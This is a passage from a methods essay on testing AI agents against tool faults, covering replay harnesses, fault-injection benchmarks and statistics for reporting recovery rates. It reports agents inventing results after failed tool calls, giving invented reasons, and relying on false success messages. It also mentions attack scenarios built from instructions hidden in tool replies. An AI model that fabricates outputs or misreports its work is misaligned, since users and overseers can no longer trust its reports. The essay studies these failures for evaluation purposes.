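Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, reduced this variation by replaying recorded tool responses. Their program first runs the agent without a fault and saves every tool response, along with the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position. It then runs the agent again, answers each matching call from the recording, and alters one response. Calls that are not in the recording go to the real tools, so the agent can take a different path after the fault. A third run can repeat the fault with a proposed fix in place.

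The tool comes with 120 scenarios, 40 in each of three groups. One group covers errors such as timeouts and refusals, and another covers bad data that arrives without an error (stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty). The third covers attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's reply. The number of scenarios that each agent passed, added up by group, was:

| Agent | Tool errors | Bad data | Attacks | Total of 120 |
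|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same totals in two agent designs) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on the bad-data group. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the altered tool reply gives the 2011 census figure, labeled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure, 1.21 billion, as current, and the other two found the 2024 figure.

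The results for the remedies need more caution. Automatic retries raised Llama's passes from 3 to 10 out of 10 both for timeouts and for refused access, which a retry should not fix. The program alters one numbered call, so the second attempt probably received the recorded success. If so, the experiment tested refusals that go away on their own. The results are also somewhat noisy. Llama passed five refusal scenarios in the main results but only three in the baseline for the retry experiment, although Mazumder and Lia got identical verdicts when they reran 36 scenarios.

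*Chronicle* (2026) extends replay by letting developers choose which steps to serve from the record and which to run live. It is meant for testing a fix against a past incident, but if everything except the final answer comes from the record, the path is fixed and only the answer can vary.

### Same fault, different delivery

*Same Error, Different Recovery* kept the tool error the same and varied how it reached the model. Its synthetic scenarios contain three kinds of error, each with one correct next action. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call; after a fixable one, it should change the value named in the error; and after a refusal, it should stop and tell the user. The researchers varied where the error appeared, whether a sentence of guidance stated the correct action, whether the failed call stayed in the history, and whether the note opened a new user turn.

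The models ran on a deterministic engine, which produces identical text whenever it receives the same request, so any difference between two forms of delivery comes from the delivery, not chance. All 630 synthetic conversations rerun as a check matched the originals.

The first study gave six open models 720 conversations each. When the error appeared in the tool's reply, as is usual, five of the six repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. When the failed call was removed from the history and a note in the user's message described the failure instead, the same five almost always acted correctly on temporary and fixable errors. Adding guidance to the tool's reply also helped five of the six models.

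The second study covered 13 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama-3.3-70B, the form of delivery decided whether it stopped after a refusal:

| Delivery | Failed call in the history | Guidance | Stopped after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | Kept | None | 95% |
| Rewritten history | Removed | Note added to the user's earlier message | 2% |
| Added turn | Kept | Same note in a new user turn | 100% |

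An evaluator could therefore use the same fault and report either that this model nearly always stops correctly or that it almost never does. Across all models, results were better with the added turn than with the rewritten history, by 3.9 points in the smaller group and 5.3 in the larger. But the difference disappears without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B (−0.1 and −0.2 points), so it comes mainly from one family of models.

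These scores measure only which step a model chooses. Because the guidance states the correct action, they measure whether the model follows advice, not whether it could have diagnosed the fault unaided.

A small test with a coding agent did look at content. The agent had to fetch data, but the server refused access. With the added turn, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a results file in 33% of runs on Qwen3-8B and 50% on Qwen3-32B, and it must have invented the contents because it never received any data. The effect sizes are uncertain with six tasks per model, but the results suggest that better delivery can prevent false content as well as bad steps.

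Correcting one step may not be enough to change the outcome of a long task, though. This could explain why the software layer that adds this guidance had no measurable effect in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The layer did help on ToolMaze, but its rules attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of explicit errors. A program given the type of each injected fault did 16.8 points better than the layer with the smaller models and 18.5 points better with the larger ones.

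### Scripting one half of the run

An experimenter can also design a test so that the agent controls only one of the two properties. To measure only the choice of step, the test supplies correct data as soon as the agent takes the right step. *I-PTC* (2026), a paper on programmatic tool calling, includes such tasks. In one, the first request for a payment app's transaction history raises an internal error and the next request succeeds. Neither the prompt nor the tool's documentation mentions the fault, so the agent has to judge from the error message whether to retry.

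If every fault clears on a retry, an agent that retries blindly gets full marks, so the test also needs faults that do not clear. Aayush Gupta labelled each fault type in ReliabilityBench by whether a retry can succeed. For example, a retry can succeed after a soft rate limit but not after an account suspension.

In the opposite design, the experimenter scripts the steps and measures only the answer. In the invoice example, the experimenter writes the log of a correct recovery (a call, a timeout, a retry and all eight invoices), gives it to the model, switches the tools off and asks for the total. C holds in every run by construction, so a wrong total can only come from how the model used the data. However, a model may behave differently when it continues a log it did not write.

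*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) comes close to this design but injects no faults. The model first receives a question and decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the test returns a prepared value, and the model must then answer without further calls. The prepared value deliberately differs from what the model is likely to remember, so an answer from memory is detectable. By contrast, the answer of 4,000 could not reveal that the agent had guessed it from February's total.

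Soni tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as medicine and finance. A fixed set of rules and two LLM judges classified each run by majority vote. The last column below is calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Called the tool | Called it and used the result properly | Share of calls followed by proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 88.2% | 86.3% | 97.9% |
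| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 85.8% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 47.3% | 59.6% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini have nearly the same overall score for different reasons. Qwen skipped the tool more often but hardly ever misused a result, while GPT-5.4 Mini ignored or embellished roughly one result in thirteen. To fix these problems, a developer would get Qwen to call the tool more often and GPT-5.4 Mini to use what the tool returns.

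Another 250 questions needed no tool. Llama-3.1-70B called one anyway on 77.7% of them, and Qwen2.5-72B on none. Without these questions, calling tools indiscriminately would have looked like good judgement.

Most of the prepared values are false in the real world, so a high score on ToolFailBench means that an answer is grounded, not that it is true. A model could also do well on ToolFailBench by always trusting surprising values, and on a test with quiet faults by always doubting them, so an evaluator who wants to measure judgement should use both tests.

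In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed one stage of the process at a time: the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output or the surrounding system. In 15,456 tests on seven models, disturbing the tool's output caused the most problems.

### Clean partners

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) paired every faulted run with a clean run of the same task and random seed. The main experiment had 2,880 pairs across 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or updating a database. The agents were two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the faulted run, the server carried out an action but its confirmation never reached the agent. To succeed, a run had to reach the right final state without doing anything twice.

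| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs that succeeded | 2,406 / 2,880 | 83.5% |
| Faulted runs that succeeded | 1,124 / 2,880 | 39.0% |
| Faulted successes among pairs with a clean success | 1,124 / 2,406 | 46.7% |

The third rate leaves out pairs whose clean run failed, which separates recovery from competence. Here, all 1,124 faulted runs that succeeded were paired with a clean run that also succeeded.

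Sah and colleagues then varied when the connection failed, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with an orchestrator that simply retries. Agents recovered in 78.4% of the pairs with a clean success when the connection failed before the server acted, and in 21.5% when it failed afterward. The orchestrator applied the same retry rule in both cases, so the difference came from what had already happened on the server.

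Much of this failure has little to do with the model. In another experiment, the orchestrator attached a unique key to each action so that a server could recognise a repeat. Only three of the 12 workflows had servers that supported the keys, and agents recovered in 33.2% of pairs. When Sah and colleagues added support in all 12, the rate rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared.

One clean run is weak evidence of competence because two clean runs of the same task can easily end differently. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, they agreed only 63.3% of the time. Repeating the clean run several times gives a better baseline, but more repeats do not make up for a small number of tasks. Gemini's recovery rate with simple retries was 21%, but with only 12 workflows, the 95% interval ran from 3% to 44%.

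### Faults that never fire

Some faults are much more likely than others to never reach the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, timeouts fired in 99% of the runs assigned to them and corrupted values in 97%. The other two faults, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, could each fire only when the agent called one particular tool, and they fired in 71% and 74% of their runs.

Suppose the fault fires in a share *q* of runs. If the agent succeeds in a share *r* of those runs and a share *b* of the runs where nothing happens, the success rate over all runs is

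*q* · *r* + (1 − *q*) · *b*

With *q* = 0.71, *r* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.90, this gives 0.284 + 0.261 = 0.545. The agent recovers from 40% of the faults it encounters, but the published rate would be 54.5%. An agent could also raise its score by avoiding the faulty tool more often.

The error can also go the other way, because an agent that never makes the expected call may already have gone wrong. Kaynar and colleagues counted all 2,100 of their runs, including 118 in which the fault never fired, and reported that 45.6% were correct. The rate among the other 1,982 is between 42.4%, if all 118 were correct, and 48.3%, if none were. Including the 118 therefore has a modest effect on the overall rate, but readers would need the log to tell whether it raises or lowers it.

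*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* instead dropped the runs in which the fault never fired. This removes the dilution but introduces selection bias. When the fault is a missing tool, the remaining runs are those in which the agent chose to call it. A weaker agent may get that far only on easier tasks, so two agents may be compared on different sets of tasks. It is safer to publish the rate for all assigned runs, the rate for runs in which the fault fired, and the share of runs in which it fired.

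The log should also record whether a fault that fired changed anything. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested its injector on every task before collecting data and confirmed that clean runs stayed clean and that each fault fired exactly once, at or after its planned step.

### Did the agent see the contrary evidence in time?

Even a record that a quiet fault fired is not enough to interpret the result. An agent that reports 2,600 may have seen a list of eight invoice numbers and ignored it, or may never have opened the list. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes these cases.

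They first define what counts as valid counterevidence. Suppose a tool returns five invoices as if they were all of March's, and a separate register lists eight invoice numbers. The register refutes the reply only if it meets five conditions:

- Authority: it is at least as authoritative as the faulty reply.
- Entity: it concerns the same supplier.
- Scope: it covers March.
- Independence: the injector has not altered it to match the false reply.
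- Sufficiency: the agent can tell from it, using only what the agent has seen, that the reply is wrong.

For each run, He and colleagues then compare when the counterevidence became visible to the agent with when the agent first used the affected fact in a message or a call. The evidence can appear before first use, after it, or never. To give every agent a fair chance to find the evidence in time, they accepted a test case only if they could show a permitted sequence of calls that would reveal it.

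The benchmark has 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, built on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Five models took part: two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A model faced a fault only on tasks that it had first solved cleanly. There were 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189. To avoid counting repeats, the main analysis uses the first run of each case by each model:

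| Fault | Where the counterevidence is | Evidence before first use | Relied on the false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | Same reply | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type changed | Same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Option of an ordered item swapped | Product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Update reported as successful but not made | Later read of the booking | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

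(The 57 is calculated from the published percentages. The 58 excludes control cases and runs without a clear verdict.)

The first row is the most direct evidence that agents can overlook a visible contradiction. The altered return date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply, but the agents relied on that date every time.

The last row is harder to interpret. In all 101 of those runs, the agent treated an update as done when it was not. In 44 of them it eventually saw that the booking was unchanged, and one might conclude that it ignored the evidence 44 times. But only 17 of the 44 saw the evidence before first using the false fact, while 27 saw it afterwards. The remaining 57 never saw it. Each group supports a different claim:

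| Counterevidence appeared | Runs | Claim that the group supports |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 17 | The agent relied on the false success although it could already see the refutation |
| After first use | 27 | The agent relied on the false success before it had checked; what it did next shows whether it corrected itself |
| Never | 57 | The agent relied on the false success without checking; nothing follows about how it would have treated the evidence |

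All 101 together support only the claim that the false success spread into the agents' work.

Agents also relied on the false success far less often when the evidence had arrived in time (17 of 57 runs) than when it had not (all 84 runs). If the rules for C require an agent to read a booking back before reporting a change, those 84 runs broke that rule. The 17 runs followed it but still got the content wrong, so they belong with the 2,600 in the cell where C holds and S fails.

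The groups contain runs from different models. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false success once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the evidence in its 30 runs and relied on the false success in all of them. The comparison between groups is not causal, because the agents chose whether to look. He and colleagues came closer to a causal test by removing a cue that prompted agents to read the booking back. The number of runs in which agents saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which they relied on the false success rose from 76 to 115.

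Agents' final statements were a poor guide to what had gone wrong earlier. By the end, agents no longer endorsed the false success in 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, but they still endorsed it in 14 of the 17 runs with early evidence. Dropping the claim also does not undo what the agent did in the meantime.

These moments are hard to find in a log. Two of the automated methods identified reliance on the false fact fairly well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.82, but the better of the two found the exact step where it began in only 51% of cases. To check the study's own measurements, three people independently labelled 120 runs. The measurements matched the agreed human verdict on reliance in 111 of them.

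### A complete design for the invoice task

One experiment can combine these pieces. The user asks for the total of a supplier's March invoices without saying how many there are. The agent has three tools: one reads invoices from the accounts system, one lists invoice numbers from a register that contains no amounts, and one opens files. The agent can learn what each source contains from the tool descriptions.

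The design crosses two factors. In half the runs, a spreadsheet in the agent's folder holds all eight amounts, so the task stays solvable when the accounts system fails. In the other half, there is no spreadsheet or other source for the amounts. The fault is either loud (the system refuses access) or quiet (it returns the same five invoices with a success code). Both faults affect the same call and persist however often the agent repeats it, so they differ only in what the system returns.

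| | Solvable: the spreadsheet has all eight amounts | Unsolvable: no other source has the missing amounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud: access refused** | The agent does not repeat the call, reads the spreadsheet and reports 4,000. | The agent does not repeat the call, looks for another permitted source, then says that it was refused access and has no total. |
| **Quiet: five of eight invoices** | The agent compares the reply with the register, finds three missing, reads the spreadsheet and reports 4,000. | The agent compares the reply with the register and says that three invoices are missing. It may give 2,600, but only as a partial sum. |

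S cannot hold in the right-hand column, so the best result there is an honest failure with acceptable steps. The register matters most in the lower right cell, where the test would otherwise penalize an agent for something it could not have discovered.

Both columns are necessary. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, similarly require tests for restarting interrupted agents to include some cases where the agent must continue and others where it must stop. In the invoice design, an agent that always stops passes only the right-hand column. An agent that sums whatever the accounts system returns fails both quiet cells. An agent that always opens the spreadsheet first gets 4,000 in the left-hand column without encountering a fault, so the log has to show whether the fault occurred.

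The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Write at least 40 versions of the task with different suppliers, numbers of invoices and amounts, so that a remembered or guessed total is almost certain to be wrong.
2. Fix the rules for C in advance. Here they forbid repeating a refused call and require a comparison with the register before the agent reports a total.
3. Run each version three times in each of the four cells, and three times without a fault both with and without the spreadsheet. That makes 18 runs per version, or 720 in all.
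4. Log whether the fault fired, whether it changed the reply, and whether the agent read the register before it first used a total.
5. Publish the exact error text and where it appears in the conversation.
6. Score C, S and honest failure separately in each cell, first over all runs and then over those in which the fault fired. Compute the intervals by resampling versions of the task, because three runs of one version are not independent.

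A wrong 2,600 in a quiet cell has two possible explanations: the agent did not read the register, or it read it and drew no conclusion. The log shows whether the agent read the register, and a scripted version of the task can confirm the explanation. The experimenter gives the model the five invoices and the register's eight numbers, switches the tools off and asks for the total. If the model reports that three invoices are missing, it can interpret the evidence and needs a rule or an orchestrator that makes it read the register. If it reports 2,600 again, making it read the register will not help, and the orchestrator should compare the counts itself and return an error when they differ.

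## How to report the difference

An experiment like the invoice design produces dozens of figures, and most readers will see two or three of them. Iannillo and colleagues, who built a fault injector called MCP-Injector, published two that give different impressions of how well agents handle faults. They ran gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. They ran each combination three times without the injector, three times with it idle and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Under faults, 88% to 97% of runs still completed, depending on the model and framework, meaning that the agent gave a final answer without crashing or running out of time or steps. But the average score for task completion, which GPT-4o mini assigned on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23.

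Runs that didn't complete scored zero, but they account for little of the drop in score. Among runs that completed both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%. Anyone who saw only the completion rate would have thought the faults did little harm.

The score can't show whether the agents carried on and gave wrong answers. MCP-Injector draws its faults in proportion to reported incidents. Of these faults, 71.2% are explicit errors, 19.1% are silent content faults, and the rest are delays and dropped replies. Over 90% are permanent, so the data was often unavailable, and the study did not label which tasks an agent could still solve. In one run, the agent told the user that it couldn't query the map search tool and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling any tool, so no fault reached it,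 and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues themselves note that such scoring gives the same low mark to an agent that correctly reports a broken tool and one that fails to use it.

The mix also contains no truncated replies, such as the one that listed only five of the eight invoices, although these caused the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. The proportions of faults the agents encountered also differed from the plan. Permanent faults that replaced words in a reply were 12.5% of the planned mix but 28.9% of the faults that occurred, because agents kept calling a tool that seemed to work. An evaluator should publish both the planned mix and the actual one.

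### A minimum report

Suppose an evaluator carries out the invoice design, with 120 runs in each of the four faulted cells and 240 clean runs. A minimum report could fit in one table (the results are invented):

| Fault | Task | Fault fired | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Unknown | Acceptable steps | Correct, given acceptable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | Solvable | 100 | 90 | 6 | 22 | 2 | 80 | 64 (80%) |
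| Quiet | Solvable | 100 | 50 | 64 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Loud | Unsolvable | 120 | 0 | 10 | 108 | 2 | 104 | – |
| Quiet | Unsolvable | 120 | 0 | 88 | 30 | 2 | 42 | – |
| None | Solvable | – | 228 | 8 | 4 | 0 | – | – |

In 20 runs of each solvable cell, the agent opened the spreadsheet first, never encountered the fault, and reported 4,000. The last two columns exclude those runs.

An honest failure means different things in the solvable and unsolvable rows. The 26 on solvable tasks are missed opportunities, which *Callability Is Not Operability* labels "unnecessarily failed", while the 138 on unsolvable tasks are the best result available.

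A run is hard to classify when the agent declines to give a total but invents the reason, for example by saying that the supplier's account is closed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) counts such runs together with invented values and reports a combined rate of 10% to 25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt. The evaluator should therefore state which column these runs go in and publish the prompt.

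A test of the steps leaves out the last column. With the quiet fault, the agent took acceptable steps in 40 runs, meaning it compared the reply with the register. In 14 of those runs, it still did not reach 4,000, so making the agent check the register every time would help but would not be enough.

Reporting only how many runs finished can reverse a ranking. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents built on Qwen3.5 models on scientific tasks, with no injected faults. The agents finished 76.3% of runs on estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and 61.7% on predicting how RNA folds. But 53.8% of the finished redshift runs did not clearly beat a trivial answer, compared with 8.7% of the finished RNA runs. The share of all runs that finished and clearly beat a trivial answer was about 35% for redshift and 56% for RNA.

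Unknown outcomes need their own column because a crashed server or a lost log doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. The evaluator can calculate the result twice, counting every unknown run first as a failure and then as a success. For solvable tasks on which the fault fired, this gives 100 to 104 correct runs out of 200, or 50% to 52%. The range can be much wider when an evaluator compares two conditions. In Gupta's study, the observed difference for GPT-4.1 was +1.06 points, but with the missing outcomes it could have been anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11. Dropping the unknown runs gives a single figure, but it assumes that they would have turned out like the others, which is doubtful if the fault itself, such as a tool that hangs, can crash the run.

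### What the rate divides by

From the faulted rows of that table, an evaluator could publish any of these as the recovery rate:

| Recovery rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all faulted runs | 140 / 480 | 29% |
| Correct, out of runs on solvable tasks | 140 / 240 | 58% |
| Correct, out of solvable runs in which the fault fired | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| The same, for loud faults only | 70 / 100 | 70% |
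| Correct or honest, out of all faulted runs | 304 / 480 | 63% |

The rates all come from the same runs of the same agent. The third is probably the best measure of whether the agent recovers. The first counts tasks that nobody could have solved as failures, and the second includes 40 runs with nothing to recover from. The fourth is useful if it is labeled as covering only loud faults.

Even the third rate depends on the evaluator's choice to inject loud and quiet faults equally often. If they occurred in the same ratio as MCP-Injector's explicit errors and silent content faults (71.2 to 19.1), the rate would be about 62% instead of 50%. With a separate row for each fault, readers can weight the results by the mix of faults they expect in their own systems.

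Real results change in the same way. In 55 of the 450 MCP-Injector runs meant to include a fault, no fault occurred. In 29 of those 55, this was because the agent never called a tool. When the 55 runs are excluded, the score falls by 67% instead of 60%.

An evaluator who sets a fault rate λ per tool step, as Babu and Agrawal did, also has to report how many faults each run met. If the draws are independent, a run with *n* such steps meets at least one fault with probability

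1 − (1 − λ)^*n*

At λ = 0.3, the chance of at least one fault is 51% for a two-step task and 88% for a six-step task. Recovery may therefore look harder on long tasks only because more faults occur in them. The number of faults also varies by framework. With the same fault profile, Iannillo and colleagues' plan-based framework averaged 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's Agents SDK, mainly because it made far more tool calls.

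### Auditing a sample of answers

A script can check an invoice total, but an expert may have to read an agent's market analysis or legal summary. In that case, the evaluator can check the steps of every run by script and have the expert audit a random sample of the answers.

Suppose an agent does 24 solvable tasks ten times each, with a fault in every run. Of the 240 runs, 216 follow the rules for acceptable steps, so control-flow success is 90%. The expert reads 50 of those 216 and finds 38 right answers. In the notation used earlier:

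P(S | C) ≈ 38 / 50 = 76%

P(C and S) ≈ 0.90 × 0.76 ≈ 68%

So a rate that sounds like nine in ten corresponds to about two in three runs with right steps and a right answer. (The audit estimates this joint share directly, whereas the two separate rates could only give limits for it.)

Fifty answers leave a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson interval for a share *p* found in *n* independent runs is

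[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.76 and *n* = 50, it runs from about 63% to 86%. Multiplying both ends by 0.90 gives 56% to 77% for the joint share in these 240 runs.

The more familiar interval, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), relies on an approximation that works badly in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The familiar and Wilson intervals differ most when the expert finds no fabrications. The familiar interval is then 0% to 0%, as if the audit had proved that the agent never fabricates, while the Wilson interval for 50 runs is 0% to about 7%.

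Small audits cannot reliably rule out rare errors. If the agent fabricates in 1% of runs, a random sample of 50 runs will contain no fabrication about 61% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did this calculation for safety tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, and found that with a 1% failure rate, it takes 299 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%.

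How the expert chooses the 50 runs matters as well. Suppose 160 of the 216 runs had a loud fault and 56 a quiet one, and the expert deliberately read 25 of each, finding 23 and 15 right. That is also 38 out of 50, but quiet faults are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its real size gives

(160 / 216) × 0.92 + (56 / 216) × 0.60 ≈ 84%

Reading extra runs with quiet faults is a sensible use of the expert's time, as long as the evaluator applies the weights afterwards.

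The audit also skipped the 24 runs with unacceptable steps. Some of those may have right answers, so the share of right answers among all 240 runs could be from 68% to 78%, before allowing for sampling error. Since there are only 24, the expert may as well read them all.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All these intervals assume that the runs are independent, but ten runs of one task usually aren't. If the agent misreads a supplier's date format, it may do so all ten times. Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. With *m* runs per task, *n* runs carry about as much information as

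*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 240 runs on 24 tasks with ρ = 0.2, that is 240 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 240 / 2.8, or about 86. The 95% interval for the control-flow rate of 90% widens from 86–93% to about 82–95%.

A correlation of 0.2 is low compared with the values Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, which ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search on the GAIA benchmark. The 240 runs would be equivalent to about 64 independent runs at the lowest of those values and 30 at the highest.

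Ignoring the correlation can make agents look different when the data can't distinguish them. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating all runs as independent made the intervals for predicting results on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard had no clear winner.

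The remedy is to use more tasks and fewer repeats of each. At ρ = 0.2, 240 runs spread over 80 tasks are equivalent to about 171 independent runs, twice as many as with 24 tasks. The audit also benefits from covering more tasks. The expert's 50 runs are equivalent to about 41 independent runs if they are spread evenly over the 24 tasks, but only about 18 if they all come from five tasks. However, new tasks take more work than new runs, because somebody has to write each one and establish its right answer.

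Whether the correction applies depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 24 tasks, the differences between tasks are not sampling error, and Zhou and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval was about twice as wide as necessary. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST, the US standards institute, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on a fixed set of tasks and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across similar tasks, and recommends estimating both with explicit statistical models. People who read a recovery rate usually want to know how an agent will do on their own tasks, so generalized accuracy is more relevant.

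Evaluators can resample whole tasks, as in the invoice design, or use the clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adopted from the social sciences. Neither method is reliable with very few tasks. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered errors also gave the wrong coverage in small samples, so with 24 tasks the interval is only approximate.

### Wording the claim

"The agent recovered from 90% of tool failures" could mean almost anything in the table of recovery rates. A better sentence names what the evaluator counted and what the evaluator left unchecked. For the 240 runs, assuming that the final database was right in 170 of them, it might read:

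| What the evaluator checked | What the report may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | "After an injected fault, the agent took acceptable recovery steps in 216 of 240 runs. We did not check its answers." | "The agent handles 90% of tool failures correctly." |
| End state | "After an injected fault, the database ended in the expected state in 170 of 240 runs. We did not check what the agent told the user." | "The agent gave users correct results in 71% of runs." |
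| A sample of answers | "An expert read 50 of the 216 runs with acceptable steps and judged 38 answers right (76%, 95% interval 63% to 86%)." | "The agent is right 76% of the time when tools fail." |

The last claim is too strong because the 76% excludes runs with unacceptable steps. The interval in that row is also calculated as if the 50 runs were independent, so the report should state how many tasks they came from.

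The sentence also needs to be about something that was tested. If a script replaced the model, as in the main experiments of Bholani and of Babu and Agrawal, the claim is about the orchestrator, for example, "With simulated tools and a scripted model, the orchestrator found another route in every scenario." If the test used a live model, the report should give the model's exact version, the orchestrator and the faults, since all three can change the result.

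A claim that the agent ignored evidence against the data also needs the order of events that He and colleagues recorded.

### The case for one headline number

Many readers will object that they need one number. A company choosing between five agents can't compare five tables with nine columns each, and a developer needs a single score to improve. A long table also lets a vendor quote whichever cell looks best.

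*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) partly meets this demand. It measures twelve aspects of reliability and averages most of them into an overall score, but it reports safety separately because an average could hide the 1% of cases in which an otherwise safe agent does catastrophic harm. The same reasoning supports reporting fabrication separately.

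They measure robustness to faults as accuracy under faults divided by accuracy in clean runs, capped at 1. For the invoice agent, counting only solvable runs in which the fault fired, that would be 50% / 95%, or 0.53. The ratio isolates the effect of the faults, but it is a poor headline metric. An agent that is right in 20% of runs with or without faults scores 1, while one that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, although it is right more than three times as often under faults.

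Plain accuracy has a different weakness, as it gives no credit for declining to guess. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that one benchmark's instruction not to guess lowered some models' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it was uncertain whether the information was enough.

Readers reasonably want a short summary, and two numbers are hardly harder to read than one. For the invoice agent, the summary could be: "On solvable tasks where a fault occurred, the agent was right in 50% of runs and fabricated in 35%." Companies that still want a single score can combine the two using their own penalty for a fabrication. The control-flow rate belongs in the headline only when the product is the orchestrator itself, and it should be labeled there as a rate of acceptable steps.
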